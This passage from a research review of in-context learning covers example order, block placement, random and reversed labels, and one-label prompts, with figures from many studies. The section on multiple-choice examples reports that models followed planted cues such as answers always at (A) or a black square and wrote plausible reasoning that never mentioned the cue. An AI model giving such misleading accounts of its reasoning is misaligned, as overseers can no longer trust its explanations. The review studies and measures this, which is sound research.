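| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Larger models were usually steadier, as the two Qwen models illustrate, but the ratio followed no clear trend with size. GPT-5-nano had the lowest ratio and was the clearest case of order mattering more than selection. Much of this came from DBPedia and AGNews, where its order sensitivity was 6.1 and 3.8 points, compared with an average of 1.3 on the other five tasks. Selection mattered 9% more than order in classification and 46% more in mathematics.

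A ratio near one doesn't show that some orders are good in general. Suppose set A scores 80% in the first order and 84% in the second, while set B scores 84% and 80%. Both sets average 82%, and so do both orders, yet the two sensitivities are equal and well above zero, because all the variation comes from particular pairings of examples and order. The measures used by Li and colleagues both include this kind of variation, which pulls their ratio towards one. Their result is still good evidence that reordering can change accuracy about as much as replacing the examples.

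Li and colleagues' two points can't be compared directly with the gap of more than 35 points that Lu and colleagues reported in 2021, because the first is a standard deviation and the second is a range. A standard deviation describes a typical distance from the average, while a range is the distance from the worst order to the best and grows as more orders are tried. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the range over 24 orders is about four standard deviations, so a standard deviation of two points corresponds to a range of about eight, still far below 35. Lu and colleagues also report standard deviations, covering several sets of examples in different orders. On SST-2, these were 10.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 0.6 for the largest GPT-3. Newer models probably account for part of the decline since 2021, but Li and colleagues also used more examples and mostly different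 tasks.

Order mattered much more in some of their tests than it did on average. Across 128 orders of the DBPedia examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 32.6% accuracy and reached 64.3% with the best order. Even with a typical spread, if two prompts differ by two points and each was tested in a single order, the difference may come from the order alone.

### Searching for a good order with labelled data

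Li and colleagues used those 128 orders to test a simple search. They measured each order's accuracy on a development set of labelled cases kept apart from the test items, then ran the most accurate order on the test items. The chosen order reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight for classification, and more than 95% for generation tasks, which were mainly mathematics. About 250 development items were enough, and more added little.

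The second figure makes the method look better than it is, because an average order was already close to the best one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, accuracy averaged over the 11 open models tested was 42.6% for an average order, 44.3% for the chosen order and 46.4% for the best order in hindsight. The search closed a little under half of the gap between the average and best orders. Some of the rest probably could not have been closed, since the best of 128 results on 500 questions is partly due to luck. The search also takes a lot of compute, because trying 128 orders on 250 items requires 32,000 model answers for one set of examples.

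The chosen orders gave almost no benefit on another dataset. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.6% on GSM8K with its best order, 59.0% with an average one, and 59.3% with the rearrangement that had worked best on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. This is unsurprising, because the rearrangement was only a rule for shuffling an alphabetical list, and the list now held different problems. Lu and colleagues' test of transfer between models is more informative because it kept the examples the same.

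### Left-to-right attention as a cause

In principle, a set of examples conveys the same task in any order. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, attribute the effect of order to attention, the operation by which a model builds its internal representation of one token from those of others. Token i draws on token j with a weight proportional to

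exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is a relevance score and mᵢⱼ is called the mask. Most current language models, including the GPT and Llama families, are causal models. Their mask is zero when token j stands at or before token i, and minus infinity when it stands later, which makes the weight zero. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and the text before it.

A causal model processes each example using only the text up to that point, so in a prompt with ten examples, only the tenth is processed with the other nine as context. The model can use all ten when it processes the test input, but their representations already depend on their positions. Moving the first example to the end changes its representation and those of the other nine, which no longer have it as context.

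A prefix model has no such mask within the prompt, so each example's representation can depend on all the others. Xiang and colleagues compared three prefix models from Google's Flan family with four causal models derived from Llama. They gave each test case ten examples in 20 random orders and took the majority answer. Among the cases where the majority was right, they counted those where at least one order gave a wrong answer. On SST-5, which rates film reviews on a five-step scale, these made up 6.7% of cases for Flan-T5-XXL and 58.4% for Llama2-chat-13B. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, the figures were 11.1% and 19.5%.

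These models differ in their training as well as their masks, among other things, so the comparison alone can't establish the cause. Flan-T5-XXL was also less accurate on the reviews, and a model can be consistent by repeating the same mistakes. However, another Flan model, Flan-UL2, was more accurate on SST-5 than any of the causal models, and its answers depended on example order in only 10.1% of cases.

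Xiang and colleagues found more direct support when they tried to reduce order sensitivity by fine-tuning the causal models so that an early example's representation was closer to the one it would have in last place. In a new set of SST-5 runs, this lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama's share of order-dependent answers from 60.5% to 29.7%. Adding a second objective, which trained the model to reach a similar internal state whatever the order, lowered it to 17.1%. Accuracy by majority vote rose by about a point. Picking examples similar to the test case did not make the models less sensitive to order.

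Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found two opposing mechanisms in small base models that sorted sentences under invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy the labels of examples that resemble the test sentence, giving more weight to later examples. About two dozen others lower the score of the most recent label. Disabling these left the model favouring whichever label came last.

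With both groups active, reordering the examples did not change the model's average margin in favour of the correct label. But on half of the prompts it shifted the margin by more than one nat, changing the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. A model can therefore have little recency bias on average and still give answers that depend on order. This may help explain why researchers find no consistent preference for the last label in later models, even though those models remain sensitive to order.

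### Moving the whole block of examples

In a chat system, the prompt writer also decides where to put the examples as a group. Such systems usually take a system prompt, which holds general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the block to four places: the start or end of the system prompt, and the start or end of the user's message. Only the last of these puts the examples after the question. They tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks.

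On MMLU, average accuracy was about 69% with the examples in any of the three places before the question and 45% with them after it. The three earlier places differed by less than three points, which was not statistically significant, but the last place was significantly worse than each of them. Cobbina and Zhou recommend early placement more generally, and the start of the system prompt gave the largest average gain on four classification and question-answering tasks. However, the MMLU tests support only the narrower advice to put examples before the question. Accuracy may be lower with the examples last because the prompt then leaves it unclear which question the model should answer.

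Accuracy alone understates the effect of moving the block of examples, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Moving the block changed up to 45.5% of Qwen-1.5B's answers on AGNews. Larger models generally changed fewer answers, but no position was best for every model. Llama 3 70B usually did best with the examples at the start of the user's message. On GSM8K, it did much better with them after the question than at the start of the system prompt.

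Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes but test neither. One is left-to-right attention, which lets early text influence everything that follows. The other is training data in which examples usually appear in the same place, so that a model has been trained little on other layouts.

### When order effects fade as examples are added

Adding more examples does not always reduce the effect of their order. Lu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the spread between orders stayed wide as examples were added, and sometimes grew. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, found a clearer benefit when they used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to separate posts promoting illegal goods and services from harmless ones. The standard deviation of the F1 score across random orders was 3.1 points with four examples, 4.8 with eight, 1.5 with 16 and 0.6 with 64. When the same model had to choose among 13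 categories, the standard deviation hardly changed, from about 1.8 points with four examples to 1.6 with 64.

Xiang and colleagues instead measured the share of answers that depended on the order of the examples, and their result was less reassuring. On SST-5, this share rose from 55.6% with four examples to 64.3% with 50 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Both findings could hold even for the same model and task. If a new order turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the overall score stays the same even though 20 people would have received a different answer. People who depend on a single decision therefore can't rely on a stable score, although it is enough for estimating a total.

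Wu and colleagues found that grouping the examples by label noticeably lowered accuracy in prompts with 32 or more examples, and that the group nearest the test input influenced predictions most. They conclude that one can safely ignore order once there are enough examples, a conclusion that holds for random shuffles, which rarely bring all the examples of one label together. Someone who pastes examples into a prompt from a sorted spreadsheet may group them by label.

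*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) leaves example order out of its analysis of text classification and linear regression, after finding that the standard deviation of the loss (a measure of prediction error) across orders was about 11% of its average. The researchers make an exception for mathematics prompts with worked solutions, where they expect order to matter much more.

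In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 examples. In classification, the spread in results across five random orders stayed low, but in mathematics and questions about detective stories it grew with the number of worked solutions. Both an ordinary instruction-tuned model and one trained to reason before answering showed this pattern. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the trend was the same when the researchers repeated the test with newly drawn examples.

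They then looked for orders in which each solution leads smoothly to the next. Their method represents each example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then looks for a path through the points with short steps and few sharp turns. With 64 geometry examples, the new order raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128 examples, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, and with 16 number theory examples, accuracy was slightly lower than with the original order.

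A stricter comparison used two orders of the same examples, both with short steps but one with deliberately sharp turns. The smoother order scored higher in all 16 combinations of model, task and number of examples. Its lead did not grow steadily as examples were added. On geometry, it shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128 for GPT-5.2, but grew from 0.2 to 2.5 for Qwen3-14B.

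## Examples with random or reversed labels

Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that film reviews with random labels in a prompt can help a model almost as much as correctly labeled ones. This suggested that models hardly use the pairing of inputs with answers. Later experiments showed that the finding holds mainly for tasks the model already knows. When the labels follow an unfamiliar rule, the model can learn that rule only from the pairing, and even one wrong answer can greatly reduce accuracy.

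### Random labels in place of correct ones

Min and colleagues compared three prompts for each task. One had no examples, one had 16 examples with gold labels (the dataset's correct labels), and one had the same 16 inputs with labels drawn at random from the permitted set. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple-choice questions, and six models, from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

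They read each model's answers in two ways and counted each pairing of model and method as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method picks the label y that is most probable after the test input x, using P(y | x). The channel method puts each label before the test input and picks the one that makes the input most probable, using P(x | y).

Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of these set-ups, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even entirely wrong labels often did little harm. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from examples when every label was wrong. In classification, its performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

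MetaICL, a GPT-2 model with extra training on few-shot prompts for many tasks, had the smallest losses, under one point. Min and colleagues suspect that such training makes a model rely on the simplest features of the examples, such as their format, and not on how inputs are paired with labels.

Accuracy also rose little beyond about eight examples, whether the labels were gold or random. A few examples may be enough to show the format, the kind of input and the label words, whereas learning from scratch how inputs map to labels would take more data.

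### What examples convey without correct pairs

If the pairing of inputs with labels contributes so little, the examples must help in some other way. Min and colleagues tested the input text, the set of labels and the format separately, using GPT-J and MetaICL on nine datasets.

Min et al. (2022) tested the effect of the input text by replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J with the direct method did worse with these examples than with no examples.

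One test of how the set of labels affects performance kept the inputs but used random English words as labels. Performance fell by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most two points with the channel method, probably because the model in the channel method only reads the label and never has to produce it.

To test whether the format of the examples matters, researchers removed either the labels or the inputs. Models then did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. But MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its gain in classification when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random labels from the task's label set. Such a prompt shows only the label words and the pattern of an input followed by a label.

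On this account, a model has already learned from ordinary text that praise goes with the word "positive", and the examples only prompt it to use that association. Someone with unlabelled reviews could then label them at random and get nearly the full benefit of a few-shot prompt. Min and colleagues also concluded that examples may fail on a task if the model has not already learned the association it requires.

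### Cases in which wrong labels did great harm

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found large exceptions in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. They introduced two measures to compare such effects across tasks.

Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope of a straight line. The experimenter varies s, the percentage of examples with correct labels, measures the accuracy y for each value, and fits

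y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ measures how many points accuracy falls for each percentage point of labels changed from correct to wrong. Across 17 classification datasets, it was 0.309 in the set-up Yoo and colleagues preferred, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On single datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, measures how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

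GLER = (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with no examples)

Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with random labels and 80% with gold labels. Correct labels account for 10 of the 30 points gained, so the ratio is one third. Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to values between 0 and 1. It can mislead when examples hardly help. With scores of 50%, 49% and 52%, the ratio would be 1.5, cut to 1, although gold labels beat random labels by only three points.

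Several differences explain why Yoo and colleagues found a larger effect. Min and colleagues mostly reported averages over datasets, which hid losses such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentences from financial news. Their test with varying shares of correct labels also used the channel method for classification, which proved less sensitive to wrong labels. Low sensitivity also often meant that the model could not do the task. Where the slope was below 0.1, even correct labels barely raised accuracy above chance, so wrong labels could not lower it much.

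However, sensitivity can exaggerate the role of the pairing when one label is rare. Suppose nine out of ten posts are harmless and the examples follow the same proportions. Reversing the labels then labels nine out of ten examples "hate". A model that repeated the majority label would fall from 90% accuracy to 10% without using the pairing. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by balancing the labels in prompts for several uneven datasets. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, so wrong pairs reduced performance beyond their effect on the label counts.

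A more detailed task description in the prompt made models less sensitive to wrong labels without lowering accuracy, presumably because they relied less on the examples to identify the task. Contextual calibration also reduced sensitivity, which increased with the number of examples and with model size up to about 6 billion parameters, then levelled off for larger models.

The effect of random labels also depends on which examples are chosen. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) chose the examples most similar to each test input, and random labels then lowered performance considerably on almost every dataset they checked. This would be expected if a model copies the label of a near-identical input. Attaching random labels to unlabelled text is therefore a poor substitute for labelling it properly when a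 system retrieves similar examples.

### Why random labels are a weak test

Some random labels are correct by chance. With two possible labels, about eight of 16 examples will be labeled correctly, and an even split provides no net evidence about what the labels mean. A model that weighs every example will then interpret the labels as it would without the examples, usually by the ordinary meaning of the words.

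A model that uses every input-label pair can give the same answers on random labels as a model that ignores the pairing, as the earlier Bayesian calculation shows. With invented numbers, suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative" over the reversed meaning, and each example doubles the odds of the meaning it fits. After eight right and eight wrong labels, the odds are still 1,000 to 1. Even 12 wrong labels and four right ones reduce them only to about 4 to 1. The reversed meaning becomes more likely only with 13 or more wrong labels, which happens in about 1% of random draws. If all 16 labels were wrong, the odds would favour the reversed meaning by about 66 to 1.

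Reversed labels are therefore a stricter test, as are neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the model can learn only from the inputs paired with them. The table gives the expected accuracy of a hypothetical model that classifies 90% of cases correctly under ordinary labels, on a task with two equally common labels. Under reversed labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches the ordinary label.

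| Labels in the prompt | If the model ignores the pairing | If it follows the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | 50% | 90% |

### Reversed and neutral labels in larger models

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on models from OpenAI and Google. For the reversal test, they used six two-label datasets with 16 examples per label and reversed a growing share of the labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed, so it gave the reversed answer about 77% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 fell only to about chance, which shows that the examples weakened its preference for the labels' ordinary meaning but did not replace it.

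Large models again did better when the neutral labels "foo" and "bar" replaced the ordinary words, losing little accuracy while small models lost a lot. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning neutral labels but less likely to follow reversed ones. With neutral labels, the instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, outperformed the base model by 9.6 points at the smallest size. With all labels reversed, PaLM followed the examples often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. The tuning seems to have strengthened the ordinary meaning of label words more than the ability to learn new ones. This may not hold for every kind of tuning, because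 text-davinci-002, which Wei and colleagues list among OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, readily reversed its answers.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two processes behind these results. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the label words, then answers from what it learned in training. In task learning, it works out a new mapping from the pairs. If only recognition takes place, then

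P(y | x, the example pairs) = P(y | x, the inputs and the labels listed separately)

In other words, it makes no difference to the answer which label belongs to which input.

One study used random labels to measure how well models recognize a familiar task, and replaced the labels with numbers to measure how well they learn a task from the examples. The prompts with numbers contained no description of the task. Because models associate even "0" with "negative" from their training, the researchers reassigned the numbers to the labels for each prompt. The tests covered 16 datasets and three model families, with models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

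Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. With eight randomly labeled examples, the smallest GPT-3 already beat guessing by about ten points. When numbers were used as labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. Small models did worse with numbers than with random labels, but the largest models did much better with numbers when given 32 examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with numbers as with the ordinary correct labels. This helps to reconcile the earlier studies, because small models with few examples depend mostly on recognition, for which correct labels matter little.

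Pan and colleagues point out that learning of this sort may be less novel than it looks. A model could learn that "0" stands for "negative" and then classify the reviews as it did before. Success with numbers shows that the model can attach new names to familiar categories, but not that it could learn a new category.

The two abilities also seem to compete during training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that stronger competition was associated with poorer few-shot performance. A model can therefore improve at one ability without improving at the other.

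### Small models and the number of reversed examples

Small open models have often failed to adopt reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse on reversed labels than on ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversal test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four of the eight datasets, in percent, again counting ordinary answers as correct:

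| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On film reviews, reversed examples lowered the model's accuracy to chance. If the model had fully adopted the reversed labels, its accuracy would have been 10% or less. For AG News, which has four topics, each topic was given another topic's name. The model used the new name only 20.8% of the time, less often than expected from guessing. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, reversed examples raised accuracy by 31 points. The model did badly without examples, so it apparently benefited from seeing the task even though every label was wrong, much as Min and colleagues would predict.

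Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override label meanings in models of this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which no answer can do. The accuracies support the narrower conclusion that eight examples were not enough. On film reviews, the model's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with one reversed example and by more than 40 with eight, so its answers were still shifting towards the reversed labels as examples were added. The prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment, which favoured the labels' ordinary meanings. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples and no such instruction.

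Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models with about a billion parameters each in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. All seven gained from examples with consistently reversed labels, and the gains generally grew with the number of examples. Three of the models were transformers, the attention-based design of the GPT and Llama families. Two were state-space models, which keep a compressed running summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token directly, and two combined the designs.

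The two studies are compatible, because the gains were measured against having no examples and the reversed answers counted as correct. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly without examples scores 20% on this scale. If reversed examples raise its score to 50%, it has gained 30 points but still does no better than chance. Wang, Tse and Zhu also repeated the experiment with varying shares of correct labels and found, contrary to Min and colleagues, that accuracy depended strongly on that share. When three quarters or more of the labels were wrong, adding examples lowered accuracy.

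Bigelow and colleagues provide a way to estimate how many examples a reversal takes. In their formula, the log odds of the new behaviour after N examples are

b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log odds (negative if the model prefers the ordinary meaning), γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose weight. The model switches when the expression reaches zero, which happens at

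N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0.5, the switch comes at 16 examples if −b/γ is 4 and at 64 if it is 8. Doubling the starting preference, measured in log odds, therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. If every example counted fully (α = 0), doubling the preference would only double the number.

As examples are added, the probability of the new behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising rapidly, then levelling off. A test that stops on the early flat part will miss the rise. Bigelow and colleagues tested for this curve using sentences from financial news with their three sentiment labels exchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that stayed at chance on Krishna Kumar's film reviews, needed substantially more examples to adopt the exchanged labels than to adopt a persona such as a narcissist. The formula's predictions again correlated closely with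 the model's probabilities on held-out data (r = 0.96).

These are small models by present standards. The 2023 results suggest that larger ones reverse more readily, although instruction tuning may work against this.

### A single wrong example among several correct ones

Prompts written by people are more likely to contain one mistake than a full set of reversed labels. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied such mistakes on two tasks that models could do with examples but performed at chance on without them. In the first, the model has to work out a hidden arithmetic operation. "4 ? 2 = 6" and "5 ? 3 = 8" both fit addition, while a corrupted example, "3 ? 2 = 6", fits multiplication. In the second, the model learns invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat".

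In one study, corrupting one example at a time in prompts for four Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained seven correct examples and one wrong one. The size of the drop also depended on where the wrong example appeared, although each example carried the same amount of information.

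When corrupting the examples turned a right arithmetic answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. Sound updating on mostly correct examples would not produce this pattern. If each example doubled the odds of the operation it fits, seven examples of addition and one of multiplication would leave the odds at 64 to 1 for addition.

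Jiao and colleagues traced the error through the network and detected both the correct and the corrupted operation in the middle layers. When they asked a model to name the operation and measured its probabilities near the output, one wrong example lowered the probability of the correct operation from 53% to 39% and raised that of the corrupted one from zero to 22%. Some attention heads in the earlier layers gave too much weight to particular positions, and some in the late layers shifted support to the corrupted operation. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

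These results differ greatly from Min and colleagues'. GPT-J could answer familiar questions from its training, and its performance fell little when all 16 labels were wrong. On the arithmetic task, the models could not tell from their training which operation to use, so they had to rely entirely on the examples.

### Which prompts need correct labels most

For a familiar task with ordinary label words, a few wrong labels usually do limited harm. Based on Yoo and colleagues' average slope, mislabelling two of 16 examples would lower accuracy by about four points. A drop of that size is worth avoiding but may be too small to notice in a short test, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the labels in a prompt are correct.

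Correct labels matter much more when the intended rule differs from the model's default behavior. Suppose a repair shop uses "positive" for a confirmed fault, as in a medical test, and "negative" for a machine that works. A customer's note that "everything runs beautifully" should be labeled "negative", but the ordinary meaning of the words suggests "positive". The model then has to infer the shop's rule mainly from the examples, and there may be too few of them even if all are correct. A simple check is to swap the two labels throughout the examples. If the model's answers stay the same, it is relying on the ordinary meaning of the labels rather than on how the examples use them.

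The easiest way to avoid a conflict between the labels' ordinary meaning and the rule is to choose words that fit the rule, such as "faulty" and "working". Neutral codes also avoid the conflict, but small models learn them poorly. If the labels can't change, the task will probably need more examples or a larger model.

Fine-tuning is another option when there are enough labelled cases. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Google's Gemma 2 on 23 difficult tasks, most with 150 labelled cases. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 64.2% with examples alone. Its average rose to 81.8% when it was fine-tuned on few-shot prompts for each task and still given examples when it answered.

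## Examples that all have the same answer

The imbalance that causes majority-label bias is greatest when every example in a prompt has the same answer. The shared answer may be a position, as in a multiple-choice quiz where the correct option is always (A), or a word, as when eight animal descriptions are all labeled "cat". Each example can be correct, so someone who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

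### Multiple-choice examples with the answer always at (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always (A). To use an invented example, "Which is heavier? (A) a cat (B) a whale" would become "Which is heavier? (A) a whale (B) a cat". For each new question, the models wrote a chain of thought (reasoning steps that precede the answer).

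Few-shot examples whose answers were all (A) steered models towards (A) even when it was wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* that the models then wrote reasoning that justified (A) without mentioning the pattern. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model chose (A) on its merits.

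Chua and colleagues tried the same pattern on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with other sets of questions, and found the effect too weak to be worth measuring. They got a much larger effect by putting a black square next to the correct option in each example and next to a wrong option in the final question. GPT-3.5 chose that wrong option 64% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the cue, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%. The researchers read 55 of the answers that followed the square, and none mentioned it.

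The reasoning behind such answers can be convincing. One question asked what would most likely strengthen long-term economic growth. The correct answer was investment tax credits, and another option was a falling stock of capital goods. After a mislabelled example pushed GPT-3.5 towards the falling stock, it generated the argument that the fall might mean businesses were investing in newer, more efficient technology. Across all the biases that Chua and colleagues tested on MMLU exam questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's responses gave a biased answer supported by coherent reasoning.

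### Training a model to ignore misleading patterns

Chua and colleagues also tried to train the bias away. They collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on ordinary questions. Then they added to each question a sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. The method needs no correct answers, because the training target is the model's own reasoning from before the suggestion was added.

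The training reduced the effect of the black squares even though the training examples contained none. Before training, the squares raised the share of answers that matched the marked wrong option by 52 percentage points. Afterwards, they raised it by 21. In a comparison model that Chua and colleagues fine-tuned on its own ordinary responses, with no suggestions added, they raised it by 34, so learning to disregard suggestions accounts for about 13 points of the 31-point reduction. The training barely reduced the model's sensitivity to the order of two responses it had to compare.

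### The same pattern in newer models

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the always-first test on newer models, using five of the task sets from the 2023 experiment. They asked each two-option question twice, once with the correct option first, as in the examples, and once with it second. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Whenever a model got the first version right and the second wrong, they used GPT-4.1 to classify its reasoning as relying on the position, mentioning it but setting it aside, or not mentioning it.

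Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as QwQ-32B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, were about as susceptible as models without such training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The effect of position was moderate compared with that of cues in the content of the examples. Both kinds of model seldom mentioned the position of the answers, but reasoning models mentioned an asterisk next to the correct option somewhat more often than the other models did. Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that a model can plausibly cite a mark as a reason for its answer, whereas "the answer has always come first" looks arbitrary.

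An accuracy gap does not prove that the examples caused the bias, since a model that already prefers the first option would have one too. In the same paper's tests with images, biased examples significantly widened the gaps only for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The other models had comparable gaps without the biased examples. The 2026 paper *Faithful or Just Plausible?* handles this better by comparing, on medical questions, examples whose answer is always at (B) with the same kind of examples whose answers are in their original random positions.

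Models acknowledge the influence of visible marks more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) looked at cases where a black square had changed a model's answer. Three reasoning models acknowledged the square's influence in 17%, 25% and 35% of these cases, while the best of the other models did so in 3%. Gemini, for example, wrote that the marked option had been correct in the examples, so it should follow the pattern.

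The largest current models may be less affected by examples of this kind. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard set of five examples worsened position bias in some models, including Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but only marginally affected DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2. The correct letters in such a set may be unevenly spread, but that is a much weaker pattern than having every answer at (A), so the result doesn't show that the newest models would also be less affected by the stronger pattern.

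### Eight examples with one label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied labels that are identical words. The main task was to read a short description and name the animal, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". Each prompt held eight examples. In the one-label version all eight had the label "cat", and the test description was of a dog. In the comparison version the labels were balanced. Liu counted an answer as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat". These are the results for six base models, in percent:

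| Model | Eight "cat" labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 0 | 53 |
| Pythia, 1B | 0 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0 | 51 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 12 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0 | 86 |

The 0% accuracy is for dog descriptions only. A model that answers "cat" to everything scores 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. The three smallest models were close to 50% even with balanced labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Qwen3-8B is the most informative case because it could do the task well.

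Liu found the same collapse when the labels were "positive" and "negative", "hot" and "cold", or "big" and "small", and when all eight labels were "dog" and the test description was of a cat. With four animals to choose from, accuracy fell to zero from between 78% and 92%. With random labels on that task, accuracy was 45% to 73%, so wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. Contextual calibration still left a 40-point gap on the cat and dog task.

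Liu also varied the number of "cat" labels. Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dogs right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none with eight "cat" labels. A single "dog" example placed last, just before the test description, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first had no effect. Liu therefore recommends ending a prompt with a correct example of a different class. Results on cat descriptions are also needed to judge this advice, because a model that had switched to answering "dog" every time would also score 100% on dogs.

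We shouldn't expect a large present-day chat model to fail as completely as the table suggests. The experiments used toy tasks with ten test descriptions per class, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the main results come from base models. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the bare list of examples. With the usual chat formatting, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shrank to 18 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with one-label examples than with balanced ones by one measure, but Liu suspects this is a side effect of the formatting.

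### How a network might copy the label

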